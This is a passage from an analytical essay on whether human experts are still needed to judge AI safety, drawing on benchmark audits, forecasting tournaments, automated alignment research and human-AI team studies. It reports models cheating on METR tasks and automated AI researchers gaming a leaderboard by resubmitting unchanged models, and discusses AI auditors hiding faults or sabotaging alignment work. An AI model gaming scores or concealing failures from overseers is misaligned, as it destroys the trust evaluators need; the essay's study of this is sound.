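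The agents could evidently write and run the code, so they would have done well on a test of engineering alone. It took someone who knew the subject to see that the research wasn't good enough. The original authors were well placed to judge this, but they had presumably already decided how they would answer the questions, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. We also can't estimate from two cases how often AI research would fail.

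*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), a mathematics test from June 2026, addresses some of these weaknesses. It gave AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose solutions they had not published. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 solutions by four AI systems in a double-blind process like a journal's, with two or three referees for each solution. They considered whether a proof was new, readable and honest about its sources as well as whether it was correct, and they could ask for minor or major revisions.

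Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system passed six. That is a much better result for AI than the two research papers, and because the judges didn't know whose work they were reading, the failures are harder to attribute to prejudice.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these verdicts are subjective and that referees have to start again with every new system. This is partly why they preferred Lean. But Lean can't handle problems that nobody can state in its language, and an AI may find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether it is worth reading.

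Assessing a safety report is more like reviewing a research paper than checking a Lean proof, because it requires judgment. An assessor has to decide, for example, whether an experiment actually tests for deception or whether an odd result deserves another week's work. AI may learn to make these judgments well, and the case for experts at this step will then depend on whether they improve its accuracy. Until then, someone has to supply the verdicts used to test an AI judge.

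### Saying what a score means

METR summarises a model's abilities with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. These range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven working weeks or more. The figures differ because METR used different ways of scoring attempts in which the model had cheated.

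The estimate is lowest if cheating counts as failure and highest if it counts as success. A company that wants to give the model a project should probably look at the lowest figure, because a faked result is no use to it. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might find that figure too reassuring, since a model that cheats on a task may also be capable of doing it honestly. The cheating is also evidence about the model's aims, which none of the three figures measures. METR did not consider the figures robust.

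A model can also get two different scores on the same test without cheating. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar puzzles, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software and 99.9% in a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model can see. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do when its developer sets it up.

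An AI assessor could report all of these figures, explain the differences, and ask what the reader wanted them for. The case for people here is that an outside expert can publish the figure that a company would rather leave out. A single score doesn't show the choices behind it, which suit some readers better than others, and a company reporting on its own model has an obvious preference among those choices.

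Experts can also make things worse by presenting a machine's output as more certain than it is. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell's study of two planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts how a region will change over 20 years. The researchers drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

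Ocean's planners showed the public detailed three-dimensional scenes and talked about what "will happen". Their audiences became absorbed in the scenes, began to mistake them for reality and stopped seeing why they needed planners. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and treated the software as one tool among several, and they kept their authority.

The lesson for a safety panel seems to be that if it presents an AI's report as the plain truth, people will reasonably ask why the panel is needed. However, the study examined whether experts kept their authority, and it doesn't show that Mountain's plans were better. It covered only two organisations, and nobody can check a 20-year prediction yet. Mountain's planners also limited the public's part in the modelling, which helped them remain indispensable. A panel should report uncertainty because it exists, not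 to keep itself in work.

### Answering for the conclusion

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to developers. After its audit found many broken tasks, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and explained why. Anyone who had followed the advice could see who had given it, what had gone wrong and what the company now thought. An AI could have written both announcements, but it would have had no reputation to lose when the first proved wrong.

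OpenAI is the only named author of either announcement, so an outsider can't tell which person would have to defend them. Three proposals would make it clearer who is responsible, each at a different stage in the life of an AI system or its output.

Heidari and Mohseni argue for keeping human experts in peer review. They would have AI openly do the mechanical checks, such as whether the statistics, code and references are right. A human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, would evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation. AI could also repeat experiments, but criticism after publication would be left to people. They want human reviewers partly because review tests whether other humans can understand the work, and an AI reviewer can't establish that by understanding the work itself.

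This arrangement uses experts sparingly, and it is fairly easy to enforce. An editor who suspects that a reviewer has forwarded an AI's opinion can ask the reviewer to explain it. The audits suggest that the division of labour is about right for now, since AI was good at finding objective mistakes. But the arrangement gives the reviewer no power over the AI system, and a busy reviewer could still sign a competent AI-written report after learning just enough to defend it.

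Robbins would give experts more power, and for longer. She wants senior practitioners in fields such as medicine, law, engineering and education to audit what AI systems tell people over a sustained period, with the authority to change professional standards, documentation and the signals developers use to train the models when they find a failure. She thinks this has to be a job in its own right, requiring decades of experience, and she complains that the people who build and evaluate AI are overwhelmingly young.

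A standing audit could catch slow or uncommon problems that a test before release would miss. A doctor who reads a model's advice for two years might notice that it keeps recommending treatments that sound right but don't suit older patients. By then, however, the advice would already have reached those patients, so an audit is a poor safeguard against a failure that would be unacceptable even once. Developers would also have to either accept corrections from people they don't employ or hire the auditors, which would weaken the auditors' independence.

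The third proposal is to have third-party evaluators work inside AI companies before models are released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see unreleased models and how the company's own staff use them, which a peer reviewer or a doctor auditing a finished product cannot.

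During an 11-week assessment at Anthropic, METR estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. An outsider could hardly have done this, but Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from properly checking the estimate. How much protection embedded evaluators provide will depend on who chooses them, what they can publish and whether they can delay a release.

The embedded evaluators are the closest fit for the safety panel in the opening example, because the dangerous decision comes before release. The panel could borrow the rule that a named person must be able to explain the verdict. Robbins's auditors would then supply a record of how earlier verdicts turned out, which the panel badly needs.

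### Too few experts, and too close to the companies

All three arrangements need people who are already in short supply. Williams, a mathematician, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". For First Proof, 30 referees met at Harvard for two days to assess 39 solutions. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October would have needed about 555 referees for two days. That is possible, but the next model may produce just as many manuscripts.

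AI can help experts use their limited time better by deciding what they should read first. Having five engineers review every task in SWE-bench Pro would have taken 3,655 reviews. The filter narrowed the list, so 1,430 were enough, about 60% fewer. But as described above, nobody looked at the remaining tasks. Where a missed fault could be disastrous, it would be worth using some of the saved time to review those too.

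A slow assessment poses a different problem from an expensive one, because a company may release its model before the experts finish, leaving them to assess a system that is already in use. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. People set such deadlines and could change them. When bridge inspectors fall behind, for example, approval waits until they finish. But experts assessing AI can get the same extra time only if somebody can make the company wait.

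Experts may also depend on the organisations they assess. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests. Neither fact shows that anyone changed a result. But disclosure only alerts readers to possible bias, and doesn't let them check whether it affected the results.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. In response, they ask for the same openness about reasons and rejections that they want whenever people judge AI proposals. Openness would help less if all the experts shared a bias, or if their reasons rested on evidence that the company had redacted. Replacing the experts with AI from the same company wouldn't remove the difficulty either.

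### Hidden politics and ordinary users

A more basic complaint is that the people who design AI tests often lack expertise in the subject being tested. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) compares AI evaluations with technical standards, such as those for food safety or medical devices. Standards bodies get much of their authority from bringing in people who know the subject, representing the groups affected and working towards a consensus. Companies and governments now describe AI evaluations in similar language, although developers often release these evaluations without any such process.

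According to Abdu and Jacobs, this lets political choices pass as measurements. Whoever designs a safety test has to decide whose safety counts, which harms to include and which languages and cultural norms to respect. A specialist in machine learning has no particular authority on child protection or election law, but can seem to gain it by publishing a test on either subject. As an example of how easily a score misleads, they cite GPT-4 passing the bar exam, which made headlines although passing the exam is not the same as practising law.

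Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on meaningful standards first and then design evaluations to fit them. They want experts in the relevant harms and the people affected to help write both. They don't think it would be enough to call evaluations standards, or even to make them more like standards, because industry has often captured the standard-setting process. In the 1980s, for example, small groups of private companies began to set standards faster by leaving most other interests out.

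This criticism weakens the case for a panel of AI specialists much more than the case for human judgment. If designing a test means choosing whose harms matter, an AI that designs one also has to make that choice, and its choice may be harder to notice or contest. The criticism also strengthens the argument for letting a wider group decide which risks are acceptable, since a nurse or a parent may have as much to contribute to those decisions as a specialist.

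Ordinary people can contribute facts as well as values. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that tests usually ignore how differently people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their own purposes. Experts don't necessarily fill this gap. A lawyer who labels an AI's answers as acceptable or unacceptable, away from any real case, may not predict what happens when a worried tenant acts on one. Schwartz and Waters also object to reporting figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" without stating what the 11% is a share of and for whom.

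FRAME is a system under development in which large panels of people use commercial AI products on realistic tasks and describe what they did, including when they gave up. The panels could show that a technically correct answer creates an hour of extra work, or that people trust a chatbot most when it is wrong. Both problems would be hard to detect with a benchmark or through testing by an expert who already knows how to use the product.

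Panels of users help less with the failures that a safety panel fears most. Schwartz and Waters would study high-stakes risks through safe substitute tasks, since they can't expose participants to real harm. A few thousand people doing everyday work are also unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in ten million uses, or one that a system hides until it has a chance to do damage, so finding those failures still takes someone who knows how to look for them.

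## The case that AI can take over

The assessor that finds those failures could itself be an AI. People who expect AI to take over can accept that human experts are useful today. They argue that a judge with a good record deserves trust, and that AI is building such records in work that seemed to need human judgment. They add that people have a poor record of understanding AI, and that AI agents could check one another through their own institutions. If these arguments are all correct, the panel in the opening example would be slower than the older AI system and would add mistakes.

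### Trust without understanding

An AI's safety report might deserve trust for the same reasons a kitchen scale does, even if nobody can follow how the AI arrived at it. Few people who use a scale could explain its electronics, but they trust it because it has been right before and because somebody tests scales.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the trust between scientists is hard to extend to AI. Researchers depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and philosophers largely accept that this takes trust as well as reliance. Such trust exists only between agents who can answer for what they do. A neural network can't answer for itself, and nobody understands one well enough to answer for it fully.

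Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* that an opaque system needs to be reliable, but that nobody has to trust it in Koskinen's sense. The example is AlphaFold2, which researchers already use. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, also thinks that Koskinen's argument doesn't apply to much of the science that uses AI. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and accepts that such knowledge can be deeply opaque.

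Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, in 2018. They held that a researcher may believe the result of a computer simulation if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. For them, evidence of reliability includes checks on the program, tests of whether the result survives small changes, and a history of successes and failures. It also includes expert knowledge, so their account still relies on people. Ortmann's argument likewise requires that trustworthy researchers have tested the system adequately. People don't have to understand how the AI reaches its verdicts as long as someone has measured how often they are right.

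A defender of AI can answer that another AI could do the measuring. Someone would first have to establish that the second AI measures well, and initially that would probably be a person. But this might take only a few people for a short time, rather than a permanent panel.

The record also has to be long enough for the question. If a system has made no mistakes in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred correct verdicts therefore rule out an error rate above 3%. Ruling out one above 0.05% takes about 6,000 correct verdicts, and companies have released far fewer powerful AI systems than that. Common questions that resolve quickly can easily provide a long enough record, and then concern about accuracy is no reason to insist that a person understand the answer. Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out the other three readings of "necessary",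 because it doesn't settle where new knowledge will come from, whether rival companies will act on the verdict or who should decide how much risk to take.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Whether a new AI system will cause an accident is partly a forecasting question, and forecasts can be scored reliably. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events that would resolve by September, such as the price of Brent crude, and earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close.

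Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one of the startups charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

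The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus also runs tournaments in which ten professionals compete against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It combines each team's forecasts into one and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The table shows the bot team's results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

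| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between professional forecasters and bots has almost closed, though the bots still haven't won. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did. A bot team's performance depends heavily on which bots are in it, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Anyone relying on AI forecasts therefore needs a record of scores to tell good forecasters from bad ones, just as with people.

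In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and do better that way. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it supplies superforecasts to clients.

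Its other objection, which matters more here, is that GPT-4.5's forecasts in the institute's earlier research had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A bot that mostly repeats the market is a copier in Rogers' sense, and it would be less useful if the people who set the prices stopped investigating. Copying is a less convincing explanation for the bots' results against Metaculus's professionals, because the bots couldn't see those forecasts, although they may have found similar questions on other markets.

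In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a formerly sceptical forecaster who has been working with the AI company Preseen says that judgment matters less in forecasting than he had assumed. He explains that people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, a shortcut AI doesn't need. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. The forecaster still regards AI's tournament wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

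A safety panel asks harder questions than these tournaments. The cup covers four months, while some of the feared harms could take years to appear. The panel also has to make conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if the company releases the system and how likely if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters in late 2026. But on short-range, unconditional questions, a panel can no longer assume that its own forecast is more accurate than AI's.

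### Statements that a group can accept

Panels also have to agree on a text. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted they would all support. The members then criticised the draft, and the AI revised it.

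The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members often agreed more after the discussions. The human mediators were other participants, so these results don't show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator. But the language models behind it are now old, and a current one would probably write better drafts.

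An international panel could use such a system to find wording that 40 experts can accept, which might speed up the slow process the UN panel warned about. This would help with coordination but replace only the person who writes the draft. The statement had authority within the group because its members had read, criticised and chosen it. The argument from self-government is therefore unaffected, and it becomes more pressing if an AI that is good at finding acceptable wording is also good at persuading people to accept it.

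### Automated alignment researchers

Fixing faults in AI models is closer to a safety panel's own subject. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, in which a cleverly worded request gets a model to do something harmful.

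For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five AI researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model with it. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

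For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero overall, so an AI researcher couldn't win by doing well on a single benchmark.

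The AI researchers found methods to reduce each of the ten faults. The leading method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

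Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance alone gave their scores a standard deviation of two points, the best would still look about five points better than it was.

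The AI researchers did no better in 30 further runs where they started from one of the human ideas than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that they didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to start. But they did use what people had already published. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the work on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition was a single run, so these differences are only suggestive, but AI researchers also seem to benefit from learning from others.

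The forum produced little variety. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, which built on earlier published work. The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the reviewer may share some of the researchers' blind spots.

In an early test that resembles the opening example, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

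These experiments weaken the claim that only people can supply new knowledge about AI safety. But people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues suggest keeping that division of labour. They point out that an AI researcher has no benchmark to work towards when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing research with a serious mistake that neither people nor other AIs notice. People would then be wrongly confident that a system was aligned.

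### People's record on AI

These gaps would be a stronger argument for human experts if the experts had a good record themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters what they expect from AI. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

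The forecast was about the best score, so the right answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, even if models do worse on the problems that LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding. The institute had already found similar mistakes on three other benchmarks, where both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to have helped much either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This weakens the case for choosing a panel of specialists over good generalists for their accuracy.

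The faulty benchmarks that several rounds of expert review missed, and the frames that AI professionals borrow from one another, are further evidence that people often misjudge AI. These studies don't show that AI would have judged better, because none of them gave an AI the same questions at the same time. A consistent mistake is also fairly easy to correct once somebody has measured it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. We know about the earlier mistakes because people recorded the forecasts and published the errors, though an AI could do this too.

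People's poor record is evidence only that their judgments are inaccurate. Voters often misjudge the economy, yet hardly anyone thinks they should lose the vote. If people misjudge AI in the same way, that is a reason to inform them better before they decide.

### Societies of AI agents

A panel's members can correct one another in a way that a single AI can't correct itself. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect AIs to work in groups too. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social interaction. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy made institutions more capable than the people in them. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

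They also describe a study that some of them worked on. It found something like an argument between several voices in the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1, though nobody had trained the models to do this. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models got better at hard problems.

Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much work into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill, and Evans and colleagues think AI agents could fill such roles. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the government's systems. If this worked for safety, the older AI system in the opening example would be one member of a panel of machines.

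But Evans and colleagues want people to stay in these institutions and say that they will. They also say that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They assert this more than they argue for it. If good reasoning requires only different perspectives that check one another, several sufficiently different AI systems could provide them. People would have to be included only if the AI systems were too similar to one another, or if people have a right to take part.

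In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme doubts the premise. He admires Evans's work, but points out that groups can be collectively stupid and that academic science yields less and less for the effort put into it. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents that learned from people would soon get stuck where people are. Holme wants to stop arguing from analogies with human society, and he worries about promises from people with a stake in them. Evans and both coauthors of the essay belong to a research team at Google. Holme's post is short and offers no data, but neither side can settle the matter by analogy.

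Real societies of agents don't yet provide much evidence either. Evans and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of such societies. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that people could pose as agents there, although it also cites an analysis that found a lot of autonomous activity.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested the idea with experiments. In one, a group of AI workers had to find the right answer among 12 using 16 clues. Each worker saw only some of the clues and could not solve the puzzle alone. A rule checked each worker's report against the clue that worker had been given, and put the valid reports in a shared table for a final model to use.

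Three workers with two clues each were together right 26% of the time, and with four clues each they were right 96% of the time. Four workers who between them covered every clue once were always right. Han then compared a small model using this arrangement with a model almost nine times as large without it, and allowed both the same number of calls. The small model did better by 58 percentage points.

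In another puzzle, several reports repeated the same misleading cue. Voting and debate didn't remove the mistake, because the reports all agreed. A rule that checked each report against the evidence put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one.

Han also simulated reporters with a reason to lie. Inspecting a tenth of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a better result than making the reporters somewhat more capable without inspections. Penalties, however severe, had no effect when an inspection couldn't reveal whether a report was false.

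A strong enough model can make an institution redundant. In three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from rules about which information was current or whose report to believe, because it could work this out from the raw material. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained something, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. So institutions helped when evidence wasn't reaching the final judge or bad evidence was getting through, and stopped helping when the judge could sort the evidence itself. The tasks were artificial, and the results about lying come only from simulations. When Han put real language models in a similar position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

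Han's institutions all worked without people once someone had designed the rules. This is good evidence that AI agents can get some of the benefits of a panel without human members, and it weakens the claim that people are necessary for accuracy. It may also weaken the claim about new knowledge, if groups of agents prove to be good at research.

However, two of Han's conditions are hard to meet in AI safety. First, the evidence has to reach whoever judges it. No reader, human or AI, could have recovered the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment just by being cleverer, so someone needs the authority to make companies hand evidence over. Second, an inspection has to be able to expose a false report. If nobody can tell whether an AI auditor is hiding something about its successor, a society of AI auditors could have strict rules and severe penalties and still be no safer. It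 also would not help rival governments coordinate unless they all trusted it.

### Replacing people's judgment or improving it

The same AI can replace a person's judgment or improve it. A company could act on an AI forecast without showing it to anyone, or a forecaster could read it and change her mind. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional helping him. Good Judgment uses AI for much of its work but always keeps people involved in what it delivers to clients.

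The research organisation Forethought and others have proposed AI tools to help people reason together better. Some would trace a claim to its evidence, and others would track how often a source has been right. Someone who read that a new model had passed its safety tests could ask such a tool which tests they were, who ran them and whether anyone had since found faults in them. With one, a programmer who followed OpenAI's advice to use SWE-bench Pro might have known as soon as OpenAI withdrew that advice.

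The short papers that Chen and colleagues required from their AI researchers have a similar purpose. Each one explained a method before the results were known, and a separate AI checked the explanation against the code. People can then understand what the AI tried without repeating the work, and the AI can't invent a better explanation afterwards. If the methods work, people can understand some findings that would otherwise only have been verified, with little extra work.

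These tools could still replace judgment if people stop checking sources themselves. Whether a tool improves people's judgment depends on what they can do with it and what they can still do when it is wrong. The tool's accuracy record doesn't measure either.

Anyone who wants only correct verdicts has no lasting reason to prefer tools that inform people, because once AI is accurate enough, people can be left out of the process. Self-government is a reason to prefer tools that inform people, since citizens need to understand what they are deciding.

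## Whether a human expert still adds anything once the machine judges better

Suppose the panel in the opening example can overrule the older AI system whenever its members disagree with it. Their changes make the verdicts more accurate only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Even if they introduce more, they could still be useful as a second check if they tend to make mistakes on different cases from the AI. An expert can lose either accuracy or this independence while keeping the other, so each needs separate evidence.

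### When people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The researchers expressed the experiments' 370 comparisons in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different scales. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone. It would have been more accurate, on average, to find out which partner was better and let that one decide.

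This average combines two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers.

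Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, once experts make more mistakes than the AI, they can also no longer reliably tell which of its answers are wrong.

Few of the AI systems in those experiments were generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and calculate. The studies were almost entirely different, but the pattern was the same. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

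The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the first, because few experiments tested the AI alone. A hospital that compared its doctors with and without AI would probably conclude that the doctors should use it, but would not learn whether the AI did better alone. Evaluators who followed the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to test humans and AI as a team could miss this too, unless they also tested the AI by itself.

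Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, and the type of task seems to explain some of the variation. In the 2024 review, the loss was 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination was 0.19 ahead, though with only 34 comparisons this could be chance. In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. An organisation could divide parts of a safety assessment this way, but the final verdict on a release is a choice between a few options.

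### Learning when to overrule

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants came for one session, did about 30 tasks without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right, which would make it hard for anyone to learn an AI's weaknesses.

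Only 10 of the 74 studies told some participants the right answers. With this feedback, humans and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two working alone, and without it they scored 0.17 below. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap widened to 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. Whether explanations help or mislead people may depend on whether they can find out if earlier explanations held up.

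Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Neither gain is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same. But the idea is plausible, and it suggests where experts could still be useful. A radiologist who learns the biopsy results can discover within months which kinds of scan the AI misreads.

A safety panel gets its feedback late, and may never get any on the worst failures. Its members could practise on models in which researchers had planted faults, but this would probably make them better at catching the kinds of faults researchers thought to plant, which may not be the ones that matter.

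### Trials with doctors, reviewers and forecasters

Medical trials are more informative about experts, because the participants are qualified and the cases have agreed answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

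The doctors may not have known how to use the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own view of a case, compare it with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), but the difference was not statistically significant. Better design seems to have brought the doctors close to the AI's score but not past it.

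In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the AI.

The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They would have been right 36 more times if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

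The AI in this trial used Llama-4 Scout, which was not a leading model. On a larger set of questions from the same source, the same software running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. Doctors working with that version would have had fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in a different role, as reviewers of an AI's work. The AI interviewed actors playing patients and drafted a diagnosis and a plan, which an experienced doctor could edit before approving. Across 60 scenarios, the approved decisions were better when the AI had done the interview and draft than when either less experienced doctors or a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants had done them under the same restrictions. This suggests that AI can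 replace the clinician who does this initial work. The comparison can't show how much the experienced doctor added, because all three groups had one.

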